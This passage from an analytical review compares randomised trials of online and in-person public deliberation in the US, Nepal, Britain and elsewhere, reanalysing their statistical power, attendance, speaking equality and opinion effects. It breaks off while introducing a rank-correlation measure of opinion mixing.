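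### Two hours in a room, five hours online

The American trial, reported in *Effectiveness of public deliberation methods for gathering input on issues in healthcare* (Carman, Mallery and colleagues, 2015), is the largest of the three. The researchers recruited 1,774 people in Chicago, Sacramento, Durham and Silver Spring. The question was whether patients and doctors should be free to make any health decision, regardless of the evidence of medical effectiveness, or whether society should ever set limits. Of these recruits, 961 took part in one of four kinds of deliberation and 377 only read the briefing material.

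Everyone answered seven factual questions before and after. The table shows the rise in the share of correct answers, in percentage points. The last column compares each method with reading alone, after adjusting for starting scores and personal characteristics. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

| Method | Setting | Scheduled time | Experts | Rise in correct answers | Effect beyond reading |
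|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | At home | 1 hour | None | 8.1 | – |
| Online deliberative poll | Live voice, online | 5 hours over four weekly sessions | Three, with recorded answers | 10.7 | 0 |
| Community deliberation | Two meetings in person, with a discussion board between them | 6 hours | Two, on the board | 11.6 | 3 |
| Brief citizens' deliberation | In person | 2 hours | None | 12.5 | 4* |
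| Citizens' panel | In person | 20 hours over three days | Seven, in person | 17.2 | 7* |

The panel's lead may reflect its extra time, so the two-hour meeting is a more useful comparison for the online poll. The online groups had two and a half times as long as that meeting, which should have favoured them, and they also had experts, but they learned no more than people who had only read.

The gap between these two methods may still be chance. The reported standard errors imply that individual scores varied by about 25 percentage points, which gives the gap a standard error of roughly

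25 × √(1/272 + 1/251) = 2.2 points

A gap of four points is therefore about 1.8 standard errors, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about zero to eight points.

If the gap is real, it may not be due to whether people met online or in person. Showers, Tindall and Davies (2015) point out in *Equality of Participation Online Versus Face to Face* that the in-person sessions had active facilitators, while students ran the online ones with minimal facilitation. The organisers planned online groups of 12, but an average of 9.5 people attended each session, and some sessions had only five. The online groups also reviewed the reading material in their first two sessions and could have forgotten some of it in the weeks that followed, while people in the two-hour meetings read and discussed it on the same day.

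Carman and colleagues found that discussion adds to knowledge, and they say this contradicts the Pittsburgh experiment, where it added almost nothing. The two results are compatible, because extra time with the material could explain some or all of the difference. In Pittsburgh, the control group kept reading for as long as the others talked, but in Carman and colleagues' trial the control group read for an hour while the deliberators spent between two and 20 hours on the subject.

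### Who could end up in which group

Few people would agree to both a three-day panel and every alternative, so Carman and colleagues only required volunteers to accept at least two of the four methods. They first randomised volunteers between deliberation and reading, then among the methods each person had accepted. Someone who could spare an evening a week but not three whole days could therefore be assigned to the online poll but never to the panel.

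This procedure allows a reasonable comparison between deliberation and reading. It doesn't make participants alike across the four methods, and the researchers warn against using these results to compare the methods. A fair comparison of the online poll with the panel would use only people who had accepted both. That may be feasible, since about a third of the participants were willing to join any of the four.

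Among people who received a place, attendance was 91 per cent in the reading group, 75 per cent for the two-hour meeting and 74 per cent for the panel. It was 68 per cent for both the online poll and the community deliberation, which met in person twice. Having to come back another week seems to have put people off more than the format did.

### Small effects on attitudes

The trial also measured six attitudes on a scale from 1 to 5, which makes 24 comparisons between a deliberation method and reading. Six of these comparisons were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce about one.

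These results don't favour either format consistently. Compared with reading, the online poll raised the importance people gave to knowing about medical evidence by 0.14 points, and the two-hour meeting raised it by only 0.04. The meeting had the larger effect on views about whether research should count for more than a doctor's knowledge of the patient, at 0.19 against 0.05 for the online poll. Only the larger effect in each pair was significant, but a rough calculation from the standard errors suggests that the two methods don't differ significantly on either question. Only the panel moved people towards putting evidence above patients' and doctors' preferences, but its 98 members met in just four groups.

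Carman and colleagues also measured how similar outcomes were within each group, which helps in judging the other trials. The correlations were mostly below 0.02, lower than the 0.05 assumed in the earlier calculations. At 0.02, the design effect is 1.22 for a group of 12, which the researchers considered small enough to ignore. For a panel of 24, however, it is 1.46, so the published standard errors understate the uncertainty in the panel's results.

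### Who spoke

Showers and colleagues counted each person's share of the turns and words in the transcripts, and found speaking time about as evenly spread online as in person. Women spoke somewhat less than men in the two-hour meetings but not online. The online discussion was an ordinary voice conversation without Stanford's timed turns, so spreading speaking time evenly doesn't seem to require a strict queue.

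They also suspect that online discussion makes black participants speak less, but the evidence is mixed. The correlation between being black and a person's share of the words was −0.13 both online and in the two-hour in-person meetings, and close to zero in the other two in-person methods. Online, black participants took about as many turns as other people, but their turns were shorter. In the two-hour meetings, they took fewer turns. A moderator who only watched for silent participants would notice this but miss the shorter turns online.

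### Nepal: the Stanford platform without video

The trial in Nepal is closer to the Finnish one because it also compared the Stanford platform with meeting in person. In May 2025, Mirko Reul and four colleagues, including Gelauff, had people discuss agricultural policy in Nepali. Gelauff and colleagues describe the trial briefly, and the technical report is *Nepalis Deliberate* (2026). On the platform, 268 people joined a single 90-minute session and stayed for about 70 minutes on average. That count includes everyone given a room. In Finland, 266 people were given a room and 237 of them appear in the results, so the number analysed in Nepal may be smaller too.

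Participants on the platform could hear but not see each other, and the software shows an avatar in place of anyone without video. This should make the trial a harder test than the Finnish one, because Huang and Li's review linked conformity to hidden faces more than to separate rooms. If faces matter a lot, the Nepalese groups should have differed more from in-person groups than the Finnish ones did. But participants could still hear voices, which mattered most in the experiments by Schroeder and colleagues.

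Gelauff and colleagues write that the Finnish findings "mostly hold" in Nepal, despite greater technological challenges. They give no figures for opinions or knowledge and don't say what the exceptions are. They also say the Finnish trial found similar opinion shifts in all three formats, but support for the fuel-price initiative fell more than four times as far in person as on the platform. If they count a gap that large as similar, they could also have written "mostly hold" despite a considerable difference in Nepal.

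The fault described earlier stopped the platform's speaking prompts from appearing during this period. Their absence probably mattered more in an audio-only discussion than it would have on video, because participants couldn't see when someone silent looked bored or wanted to speak. The fault should have made the platform look worse, so any similarity to the in-person groups would be more impressive than it seems, and any shortfall might disappear once the prompts work. But the prompts may also have little effect, and this trial can't distinguish between these explanations.

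The session's length limits what the trial can show. It lasted ninety minutes, including instructions, which left each person only a few minutes to speak. If neither format had time to change many minds, the shifts would be similar because both were small. Gelauff and colleagues also don't say who moderated the in-person groups. If trained people did, the formats differed in moderator as well as in place and the visibility of faces.

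### Britain: only the place changed

The British trial avoided most of these problems. Nesta's *We tested deliberation's biggest assumption. It didn't hold up* describes 36 workshops on AI in public services that the research and innovation foundation ran between July and November 2025. Half were in person, in Newcastle, Birmingham and London, and half were online. Nesta randomly assigned the 280 participants to workshops. Every workshop lasted three and a half hours and used the same materials and facilitation guide, and one core team of facilitators worked in both formats. Online and in-person participants all used Zeitgeist, Nesta's own platform.

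Four outcomes were compared:

| Outcome | Result | Difference between formats |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of deliberation | 4.76 out of 5 on average | None detected |
| Effectiveness of the process | Rated highly | None detected |
| Change in attitudes to AI | +0.39 on a scale from 1 to 5 | None detected |
| Enjoyment | 9.26 out of 10 in person, 8.75 online | 0.51 (p = 0.007) |

Nesta's statistical model accounts for similarity among people in the same workshop, which many studies in this field do not do. The enjoyment gap would remain statistically significant after correcting for the four outcomes tested. The gap is consistent with the other trials. In Finland, far more people were very satisfied at the hotel than on Zoom, and in the American trial the online poll got the lowest ratings of the four methods for its value and for its effect on participants' opinions.

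The attitude measure is harder to interpret because it averages comfort with AI in the public sector, its perceived benefit to society, trust in it, self-rated knowledge of it, and people's sense that they can influence decisions about it. Three and a half hours on the subject would probably make most people feel better informed in any format. A large rise in self-rated knowledge that was equal across formats could obscure a difference in trust, so separate results for the five measures would be more informative.

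Participants in an afternoon workshop also don't stay overnight or share several meals, so they have little time for the informal contact that may explain the larger in-person shifts in Finland. The British result could therefore hold for afternoon workshops but not for weekend events.

### What the enjoyment gap can't rule out

Nesta accepts that the data don't prove the formats identical. But it argues that because the trial could detect a half-point gap in enjoyment, "any difference we missed elsewhere is likely smaller still", which doesn't follow.

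If the true gap in enjoyment were exactly 0.51 points, almost a quarter of trials like this one would fail to detect it. The p-value of 0.007 corresponds to about 2.7 standard errors, so the standard error was about 0.51 / 2.7 = 0.19 points.

Half a point also means something different on each scale. Attitudes, measured from 1 to 5, moved by 0.39 points overall. Suppose they had risen by 0.64 in person and 0.14 online. The average would still be 0.39 and the gap would be 0.50, just under the enjoyment gap, but online deliberation would have had less than a quarter of the in-person effect. Expressing the enjoyment gap as a share of its scale makes the comparison fairer, but half a point out of 10 is then equivalent to 0.2 points on the attitude scale, about half of the average shift.

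Nesta's inference about quality is true but uninformative, because the average rating was 4.76 out of 5. Assuming equal numbers in each format, even a perfect score in one would leave the other at 4.52, so the gap could not have reached half a point however much the discussions differed. Nesta itself says that the high ratings left little room for a difference to appear.

What the trial could have missed on attitudes depends on how much individual changes varied, which Nesta doesn't report. The standard deviation of 2.5 points assumed for Finland's scale from 0 to 10 corresponds to 1.0 on Nesta's scale. Averaging five answers would reduce it, perhaps to 0.6. With 140 people per format in groups of eight and a within-group correlation of 0.02, the standard error of the difference is then between

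0.6 × √(1.14 × 2/140) = 0.08 and 1.0 × √(1.14 × 2/140) = 0.13

In Finland, meeting on Zoom probably reduced the shift by about a third. The same reduction in Britain would mean a rise of 0.47 points in person and 0.31 online. Nesta's trial would have missed that gap of 0.16 about half the time with the smaller standard error, and about three-quarters of the time with the larger one. So the two trials don't contradict each other, even though only one appears to show a difference.

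A large online disadvantage is less likely. If the online shift had been only a quarter of the in-person one, the gap would have been about 0.47 points, and the trial would almost certainly have detected it. This is a better argument for online workshops than Nesta's, but it doesn't rule out a loss that some organisers would consider too large.

Nesta has an interest in the result, since it offers to design deliberation for organisations and describes the successful format as a well-designed workshop on its own platform. It also says the findings may not apply to Zoom, Teams or other suppliers' tools. Nothing in the design suggests bias, but a confidence interval for each outcome would let prospective clients judge the claim without having to trust Nesta. Nesta also concludes that the extra enjoyment of meeting in person will rarely justify the cost, but the article gives no cost figures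 to support this.

### How large a difference each trial could have missed

The three trials used different scales, so it helps to express differences in standard deviations. The smallest true difference that a trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting is about

2.8 × √(D₁/n₁ + D₂/n₂)

where n is the number of people in each format and D is the design effect. The table uses a within-group correlation of 0.02 throughout. For Nepal, it also assumes that as many people met in person as on the platform.

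| Comparison | The same in both formats | Different, apart from place | Smallest difference likely to be detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, online poll and two-hour meeting | Question, reading material, questionnaire | Length, facilitation, experts | 0.27 |
| United States, online poll and panel | Question, reading material, questionnaire | Length, facilitation, experts, group size | 0.40 |
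| Nepal | Topic | Visibility of faces, perhaps the moderator | 0.27 |
| Britain | Length, materials, facilitators, software | Almost nothing | 0.36 |

The British trial has the best design but one of the smallest samples. The American trial has more people, but its comparison is hard to interpret. In Nepal, a larger in-person group would have reduced the smallest detectable difference, but only to about 0.19, because the platform group had 268 people.

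Whether these figures are good enough depends on how much deliberation changes opinion. Using the standard deviation assumed for Finland, in-person deliberation there shifted opinion by between 0.4 and 0.7 standard deviations. If half of that effect were lost, the difference would be 0.2 to 0.36 standard deviations. The trials would have had a fair chance of detecting this loss on a topic like fuel taxes, where opinion moved a lot, but would often have missed it on drug-use rooms.

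Detecting a difference of 0.2 with the same reliability would take about 460 people per format, in groups of ten. The Finnish Zoom and hotel groups and the British workshops all had human moderators, and together they include about 374 people online and 340 in person. If the researchers pooled the individual answers from these studies, they could expect to detect a difference of about 0.23.

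## Live and delayed discussion compared

Almost all the discussion in the trials described so far was live. A message board, where people don't have to be free at the same time, is the easiest format to open to thousands of people. But the few studies that compared live and delayed groups mostly examined how people discussed an issue, not whether they changed their minds. The largest trial of a delayed forum did measure opinions, but it had no live discussion for comparison.

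### Longer posts, fewer exchanges

A 2010 experiment by Tucey, which Davies and Chandler summarise, compared discussions of global warming and stem cell research held in person, live online and in a forum open for 24 hours. Both online formats produced a wider range of views and more equal participation than meeting in person. The in-person discussions were of higher quality, drew more on personal experience and were more enjoyable.

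Participation was more equal in the delayed online forum than in the live one, but people in the delayed forum more often repeated points or stated a position without answering anyone. The delayed forum was open for only twenty-four hours. Someone who posted in the evening and looked again the next morning had time for perhaps one reply before it closed, so a two-week forum might have produced more of an exchange.

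Davies and Chandler also describe three text forums that the Dutch city of Hoogeveen ran in 2001 and 2002. Posts in the delayed forum averaged 179 words, compared with 30 and 46 in the two live ones. Saying 179 words aloud at 150 words a minute would take more than a minute, longer than a 45-second turn on the Stanford platform. The delayed forum also had more replies and more verbal attacks, while participants in the live forums seemed to understand each other slightly better. But nobody assigned people to these forums, and one live forum was much stricter than the other about which posts it allowed.

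Davies and Chandler treat both studies as evidence that delayed discussion is less interactive, even though Hoogeveen's delayed forum had more replies. A discussion can have more replies and still be less interactive if some replies don't address the point of the post they answer.

### A Finnish experiment on timing and names

Strandberg and Berg reached a more favourable conclusion about delay. In November 2013, 50 people in Finland took part in online discussions that were either live or delayed, and either anonymous or not. Delay had the most positive influence on the quality of discussion, and anonymity made little difference.

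This doesn't necessarily contradict Tucey's experiment. Someone with a day to write can give more reasons and explain them more clearly, which would raise the discussion's score on any measure of justification. The same discussion could score badly on a measure of how well people answer each other.

The experiment was also very small. Fifty people in four combinations of timing and anonymity is about a dozen in each, and the numbers were uneven because some people dropped out just before the discussion. With 25 people on each side of a comparison, the smallest difference the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting was

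2.8 × √(1/25 + 1/25) = 0.79 standard deviations

That figure ignores similarity within groups, which would make it larger. The experiment detected an effect of delay anyway, so the effect was probably large in this sample. But a dozen people may form only one or two discussion groups, and a single good group could account for much of the effect. The weak result for anonymity is uninformative because the experiment would usually have missed a moderate effect.

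The discussions may have differed in more than timing. *Designing for democracy* (Strandberg, 2014) reports a Finnish online experiment from the same year with 70 participants, including a control group. It tested whether a forum designed on deliberative principles has better effects than online discussion without such a design. The archive entry for the data, *Online Deliberation of Swedish-speaking Finns 2013* (Strandberg and Berg, 2015), is linked to both articles, and 50 people in discussions plus 20 controls would make 70, so the articles probably describe one experiment. If they do, some of the improvement that Strandberg and Berg attribute to delay may come from the forum's rules.

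Strandberg found that deliberative design generally improved outcomes such as trust, willingness to take part in civic life and the coherence of people's opinions, though not all of them. Participants answered questions about these outcomes only after the discussion, so the results can't show how much anyone changed. Random assignment makes a comparison of final answers fair on average, but with groups this small, people in one condition could easily have started out more trusting than people in another.

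According to the archive entry, the participants discussed whether same-sex couples should have the right to adopt, and they were not a random sample. Extra time to look things up might matter more for a technical subject like fuel taxation.

### Anonymity is a separate choice

Neither timing nor text makes a discussion anonymous, though people often associate delayed text with anonymous strangers. Min's students used their real names in a live chat, and an organiser can require names on a message board just as easily.

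The evidence on anonymity is mixed. *The impact of anonymity and issue controversiality*, another experiment on online discussion, found that anonymity doesn't necessarily lower the quality of discussion and mattered less than how controversial the issue was. Davies and Chandler describe an experiment in which Korean voters discussing an election were more engaged when they could post anonymously, but outside raters scored the discussion higher when it included cues to people's identity. They also describe a company that stopped letting employees post anonymously on its internal forum. Employees then posted less, wrote shorter messages and got fewer responses.

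*Deliberation and Identity Rules* (2020) covers far more text, 45 million comments on Huffington Post news articles. At first, users could easily change their pseudonyms. In December 2013 the site began requiring them to authenticate their accounts, and in June 2014 it moved commenting to Facebook, where most people appear under their real names. Comments became more complex in the middle period, when users needed an authenticated account but could still use a pseudonym. Complexity is only one sign of careful reasoning, and the authentication requirement may have driven some users away without changing how the others wrote. The news also changed over the first two periods, which ran from January 2013 to June 2014.

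If holding participants accountable without fully exposing them does improve discussion, an organiser could let them use fixed pseudonyms and keep their real names private. This is also possible in live chat, so it is not a reason to choose delayed discussion.

### The effect of an invitation and the effect of taking part

Delayed forums make it hard to say who took part. At an in-person event, a participant is someone who turns up and stays. On a message board, one person may post every day, another may read everything without posting, and a third may never log in.

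Suppose an organiser invites 1,000 people to a forum about a congestion charge and surveys another 1,000 who get no invitation. Of those invited, 250 post. Posting raises their support for the charge by 0.8 points, and the forum has no effect on the other 750. Compared with the control group, average support among everyone invited rises by

250 × 0.8 / 1,000 = 0.2 points

Being invited has an effect of 0.2 points, and taking part has an effect of 0.8. The second figure is the first divided by the share of invited people who took part (0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8). Comparing the 250 posters directly with the control group would be less reliable, because people who choose to post may be more interested in the subject and might have changed their minds anyway.

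The division is valid only if an invitation has no effect on people who don't post. Suppose another 250 people read the forum in silence and their support rises by 0.2 points. The average rise among those invited is then 0.25, and the division puts the estimated effect of posting at 1.0 instead of 0.8. Dividing also magnifies uncertainty. A standard error of 0.05 for the effect of the invitation becomes 0.2 for the effect of taking part.

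A city that wants to know how opening a forum would change public opinion needs to measure the effect of inviting people. Finding out what people think after discussing an issue requires measuring the effect of taking part, but the participants will have selected themselves.

### Who used a British forum

The main evidence on both effects comes from Smith, Wales and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring the deliberative quality of an online experimental mini-public*. They randomly assigned 6,009 members of a British survey panel to three groups of about 2,000. The first group received background material and could read and answer other people's posts on a moderated message board. The second had the same material and board and could post, but could not see anyone else's posts. The third only filled in surveys.

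Participants discussed anti-social behaviour by young people for ten days and community cohesion for another ten, in either order. The organisers opened new threads every two days, with written information and videos. Hazel Blears, the cabinet minister responsible for communities, promised in a video to consider what participants wrote.

| | Could read and reply | Could post but not see others' posts | Surveys only |
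|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 2,004 | 2,003 | 2,002 |
| Completed the questionnaire | 1,409 (70%) | 1,305 (65%) | 1,622 (81%) |
| Logged in | 1,073 (54%) | 1,216 (61%) | – |
| Posted at least once | 526 (26%) | 643 (32%) | – |

About half of those invited to the delayed British discussion run by Smith and colleagues never logged in, and only a quarter wrote anything. In the American trial by Carman and colleagues, 68 per cent of the people with a place in the live online poll attended. Money may explain some of the difference. The British participants got an extra entry in a prize draw for every ten minutes or more they spent online, because Smith and colleagues wanted an incentive that public authorities could afford for thousands of people. The Finns who spent a weekend at the Citizens' Parliament each received 200 euros. Paying participants well might keep many more of them in a delayed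 forum, but it would reduce the forum's cost advantage.

People posted more when they couldn't see other people's posts. The gap was already there at login, before anyone could have seen a post. Among people who logged in, 53 per cent posted on the board that hid other people's posts and 49 per cent on the shared board, a difference that could be chance. Seeing other people's posts may discourage some readers, who find their point already made or don't want an argument, but this can't explain the gap at login.

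The people who posted on the shared board were not typical of those invited. Women's odds of posting were about 1.6 times men's, and people aged 55 and over had about 1.8 times the odds of the youngest participants. People with more education or a strong interest in politics were also more likely to post. In *Deliberation and internet engagement*, a companion paper on the same trial, Sturgis, Smith and colleagues conclude that participation tends to reinforce existing political inequalities. That fits the results for education and political interest better than the result for gender, since women spoke somewhat less than men in the American two-hour meetings.

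Smith and colleagues also say that how often people used the internet didn't appear to affect participation. But frequent users had an estimated 1.65 times the odds of posting, about the same as the gap between women and men. The estimate is imprecise (95 per cent confidence interval about 0.96 to 2.8), so it is compatible with anything from no difference to a very large one. In the group that couldn't see other posts, frequent users were significantly more likely to log in.

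*Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* (2025) warns that when a few active users dominate a discussion, people who only read it may get a distorted idea of public opinion. The social explanation of opinion change suggests that people adjust their views towards what they take to be the majority view. If so, silent readers in a delayed forum may adjust towards a view that most people don't hold. In a live group with a moderator or a speaking queue, more of the members speak.

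### Did the British forum change opinions?

The early results cover 13 questions about young people's behaviour, nine of them on policy. The people invited to the discussion did not differ significantly from the control group on any of the 13. The trial was large enough for this to be informative, because every 95 per cent confidence interval lies within a quarter of a point of zero. Inviting people to the forum therefore had little or no effect on their average opinion.

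However, this comparison includes only people who completed the questionnaire. In the discussion group, 30 per cent didn't complete it, compared with 19 per cent in the control group. If the forum mainly put off people who cared little about the subject, the people who remained were no longer quite comparable with the controls.

Smith and colleagues then estimated the effect on people who took part. On the policy questions, the average effect was 0.05 points for being invited, 0.15 for logging in and 0.40 for posting. They concluded that contributing to the discussion changes opinions and that reading without posting has little effect on them.

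These averages ignore the direction of each effect, so they would be above zero even if the forum had changed nothing. By chance alone, an estimate lands about 0.8 standard errors away from zero on average. The standard errors for being invited average 0.060 across the nine policy questions, so chance would produce an average effect of

0.8 × 0.060 = 0.048

The reported figure is 0.049. Chance would produce about 0.13 for logging in, close to the reported 0.15. Only the estimate for posting, 0.40, is well above the roughly 0.18 that chance would produce.

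The result for posting has another problem. Smith and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate which members of the control group would have posted if invited, and compared the real posters with them. Like the simple division, the model assumes that the invitation doesn't affect people who don't post. If so, the effect on everyone invited should be about 26 per cent of the effect on posters. The table compares that prediction with the results for the four policy questions on which posting had a statistically significant effect. Positive numbers mean more disagreement with the proposal.

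| Proposal | Estimated effect of posting | Implied effect on everyone invited | Measured effect on everyone invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong legal punishment for young people who misbehave | 0.92 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| More activities for young people | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Better role models | −0.42 | −0.11 | 0.01 |
| Better monitoring by adults in the neighbourhood | −0.32 | −0.08 | 0.01 |

The results for posters and for the whole invited group don't match. If the 26 per cent who posted had turned against providing more activities by 0.62 points, the whole group should have moved by about 0.16. It didn't move at all, and the gap is more than three standard errors. The other three gaps are between 1.7 and 2.5 standard errors. Posters may have made up more than 26 per cent of those who completed the questionnaire, which would make the mismatch larger.

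The figures could be reconciled if people who didn't post moved in the opposite direction from those who did, but the model assumes that non-posters didn't move. It seems more likely that the model misidentified who in the control group would have posted, since age, sex, education and political interest are a poor guide to who will write on a message board. Smith and colleagues had already rejected matching posters with similar people in the control group, partly because the results changed considerably with the choice of matching variables.

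Dividing the effect among everyone invited by the share who posted gives an estimate of the effect on posters without guessing who in the control group would have posted. On legal punishment, the question with the largest estimated effect of posting, the result is 0.10 / 0.26 = 0.38 points, with a standard error of about 0.21, which is not statistically significant. A real effect on posters is still possible, because a shift of a quarter of a point among everyone invited, about the largest the data are consistent with, would mean nearly a full point among posters if nobody else moved. The trial is therefore good evidence that a lightly used forum doesn't change a population's opinion, but weak evidence about what happens to people who join the discussion.

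In a later journal article, *Taking political engagement online*, Smith, John and Sturgis (2013) report modest shifts among people who contributed. They question whether such forums are an effective way to get informed public input, because the contributors were a small, self-selected minority who made little use of the background information.

### Time to read is not the same as reading

The case for delay depends on people using the extra time to read. In the British trial, only 40 per cent of those who posted in the shared forum opened the supporting material, compared with 63 per cent of those who posted without seeing anyone else's contributions. Smith and colleagues suggest that other people's posts distracted forum users.

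A large forum can produce more text than most participants would read. The 526 posters were split between two discussion groups, about 263 in each. If each wrote one post of the average length in Hoogeveen's delayed forum, a group would produce about 47,000 words, which would take more than three hours to read at 240 words a minute. A live group of ten says much less, but each participant hears everything the others say.

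Smith and colleagues report no systematic differences in knowledge between the three conditions, but they give no separate scores from a factual test. Many of their participants never opened the material, and most of the learning in the Pittsburgh experiment came from reading, so a large gain would have been surprising. An organiser could encourage reading by showing participants the material before letting them post.

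None of this shows that delay itself reduces learning. The British forum combined delay with text, a very large group, weak incentives and optional reading. A moderated board for ten people, each paid to read a booklet, might work quite differently. To isolate timing, a trial would have to randomly assign people to live or delayed text discussion and keep group size, payment, rules about names and briefing material the same. It would also need a spoken group to show how much of any remaining gap came from typing.

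### Writing without a conversation

*Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation* (American Journal of Political Science, 2023) randomly assigned people to discuss an issue online, think it through alone or only receive information. Discussion brought more benefits than thinking alone on several measures. There was little sign that differences in education, race or gender, or a dislike of conflict, made discussion less valuable than thinking alone. The paper also sets out the case for individual deliberation, which an organiser might prefer if people in a large forum rarely answer each other. People could do it whenever they liked, without some of the problems of group dynamics, and presumably at much lower cost when large numbers take part.

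The British participants who could post but not see other posts were in a similar position to the individual deliberators. On the policy questions, they differed from the control group by an average of 0.045 points, again about what chance would produce. Writing down an opinion next to background material seems to do little to change it, at least when people can skip the material.

In newer systems, software mediates between the participants. Researchers at Google DeepMind described one such system, the Habermas Machine, in *Science* in 2024. Each member of a small group writes an opinion, and a language model drafts statements that the whole group might endorse. The members rank the drafts and criticise the top-ranked one, and the model revises it. Participants preferred these statements to ones written by human mediators, and their views tended to converge afterwards.

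Opinions can converge like this without a net shift. The convergence may have a social cause, since members can infer roughly where the group stands from a draft written to win over everyone. The human mediators also worked in writing, so the comparison only tests the effect of who drafts the statement. It leaves open whether the same people would have moved further by talking to each other.

Other platforms ask participants to write short statements and vote on other people's, usually without a way to reply. This works well for large groups because voting takes seconds and nobody has to read a long thread. But a single vote on each statement records only what someone thinks at that moment, so it can't show whether the process changed anyone's opinion.

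## Whether information, arguments or other people move opinions

Participants in a deliberative poll read a balanced briefing, hear arguments and find out what the rest of their group thinks. Any of these could change their opinions, and how much the discussion format matters depends on which one does.

Suppose support for a congestion charge rises by 0.8 points over a weekend of deliberation in a hotel. If the briefing accounts for 0.6 points of that, an online format with the same briefing would produce three-quarters of the shift even if its discussion had no effect. If the briefing has no effect and neither does the online discussion, there would be no shift online. If people in the hotel changed their opinions mainly because they wanted to agree with the strangers they had met there, a smaller online shift may be closer to what they would think on reflection.

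An experiment in Geneva shows that a poor discussion can produce a large shift in opinion. In *Small Differences that Matter*, Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville (2014) had people discuss political rights for foreigners under three procedures. Some had to take a position at the start, some did not, and some reflected first. Opinions changed most among people who did not have to take a position at the start. But in that condition Baccaro and colleagues found no learning, poor discussion and the strongest group influence.

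### Reading compared with discussing

In 2011, an Irish project called We the Citizens brought 100 people together in person for a weekend, at tables of eight with trained facilitators. One session dealt with how to close the government's budget deficit. Another 101 people, who had wanted to come but couldn't, received the same papers on that topic, and a control group only answered the surveys. O'Malley, Farrell and Suiter (2020), in *Does talking matter?*, conclude that discussion had an effect separate from that of information. An earlier conference version, *Assessing the impact of deliberation and information on opinion change* (2012), gives these percentages:

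| Position | Discussion and papers | Papers only | Surveys only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against a property tax | 58 to 40 | No significant change | No significant change |
| For water charges | 62 to 85 | No change | 49 to 54 |
| Against selling state assets | 49 to 91 | 53 to 49 | 50 to 46 |
| For concentrating on spending cuts | 66 to 74 | 61 to 66 | 63 to 68 |

Discussion seems to have made a very large difference on state assets and very little on spending cuts, where all three groups moved the same way. But people at the weekend also heard the experts speak and could question them, while the others only had the experts' papers. The two experts agreed on state assets and student fees, the only two of eight questions on which individuals at the weekend changed their answers significantly more than people who had only read. Hearing two experts agree in person could have produced these larger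 shifts even if the conversation at the tables had no effect.

O'Malley and colleagues didn't assign people to the groups at random, and those who came for the weekend were already more interested in politics. The researchers also couldn't check whether the people at home had read the papers. In Pittsburgh, where participants read under supervision, average opinion moved substantially and discussion added nothing significant to the shift. The two results are compatible if a briefing changes opinions only when people read it. An online event that leaves the reading to participants could then produce smaller shifts for a reason unrelated to video or text.

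In *Reflecting on the boundaries of the demos*, Maier and Bächtiger (2024) randomly assigned 286 German participants to three groups to study opinions on whether foreigners who had lived in the country for at least five years should be able to vote. The control group read a general text about voting. The second group read three arguments for the change and three against. The third group read the same six arguments, then wrote a response to two comments, one on each side, that appeared to come from other participants. The researchers had scripted both comments, so participants did not talk with each other.

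The table compares both treatments with the control group, with standard errors in brackets. The percentages come from converting the published regression coefficients.

| Outcome | Reading | Reading and responding |
|---|---|---|
| Support for voting rights, from 0 to 100 | −1.85 (2.12) | −3.02 (2.15) |
| Number of arguments participants could list | 20% more | 52% more |
| Complexity of those arguments, scored by software | +1.56 (0.85) | +1.53 (0.85) |

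Responding to the comments lowered support by about 1.2 points more than only reading them did. The standard error of that difference should be about 2 points, so the true difference could be zero or as large as about five points. Complexity rose by the same amount whether or not people wrote a response. The only clear difference was that people who responded gave more arguments, but they had just practised putting arguments into words.

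Maier and Bächtiger emphasise that sceptics became more sceptical, which they call a clarification effect. Among people who began on the sceptical side, 36.7 per cent became more sceptical after responding to the comments, compared with 24.1 per cent in the control group. One of their models estimates the effect of responding at −7.5 points for someone who started at zero and −3 points for someone who started at the average of 41. The model's estimates for people who only read follow almost the same pattern, so reading may account for most of the clarification too.

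The effect of deliberation may also depend on the subject. Smets and Isernia found that deliberation made people's beliefs about technical issues, such as climate change, more complex and nuanced, but strengthened the beliefs they already held about immigration. A comparison of formats on an issue like foreigners' voting rights should therefore report opinion changes among supporters and opponents separately.

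The German research funder DFG describes a follow-up study on voting rights in Germany, France and Spain, to be done in collaboration with a project in the United Kingdom. The British experiment adds live text exchanges between real participants, which should show whether having someone to reply to matters.

### Who said what to whom

Researchers can use transcripts to look for what was said before someone changed their mind. Westwood (2015), in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, studied an online deliberative poll held in January 2004, shortly before the American presidential primaries. Participants met for five one-hour voice-only sessions. Coders scored 2,332 relevant statements from 15 groups on the justification scale of the Discourse Quality Index, which runs from 0 (no justification) to 3 (sophisticated justification). They also recorded whom each speaker was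 addressing.

Speakers addressed a particular participant in 821 of these statements, about a third of the total. They gave better justifications when they did so, with 75 per cent of these 821 statements scoring 2 or 3, compared with 41 per cent of statements to the whole group. Participants had to request the microphone before speaking, so asking for a turn doesn't by itself stop people from answering each other. This is mildly encouraging for the Stanford platform, although its 45-second limit may still shorten answers.

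Westwood then counted the justified statements each person heard from participants more liberal or more conservative than they were on each issue. Each statement from a more liberal participant was associated with a liberal shift of 0.21 to 0.34 points on a five-point scale. Statements from more conservative participants were associated with smaller conservative shifts, which were significant on three of the four issues. Gains in knowledge did not predict opinion change.

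Part of the link between statements and shifts could be a statistical artefact. Someone who first picks the most conservative answer can only disagree with more liberal people, and can only move in a liberal direction. If that first answer was partly random, the second will on average be more liberal whatever anyone says in between. Westwood's main models adjust for party and for how far a person started from the group's median, but not for the person's starting opinion. The counts also leave out unjustified statements, so they can't show that those would have persuaded people less.

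Knowledge on the overall test didn't predict opinion change, which is not very surprising because most of the questions asked which presidential candidates supported which policies. Learning that a candidate favours free trade gives people little reason to change their own minds about it. The issue-specific questions didn't predict opinion change either, but Westwood notes that many participants already held strong views on these well-known issues. In the online foreign-policy poll of 2003, people who knew more at the end had usually changed their opinions more.

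### Opinion mixing

The rank correlation that Goyal and colleagues use to measure "opinion mixing" is meant to distinguish reconsideration from conformity. This correlation, Kendall's τ, compares the order of every possible pair of participants before and after the event:

τ = share of pairs that keep their order − share of pairs that swap

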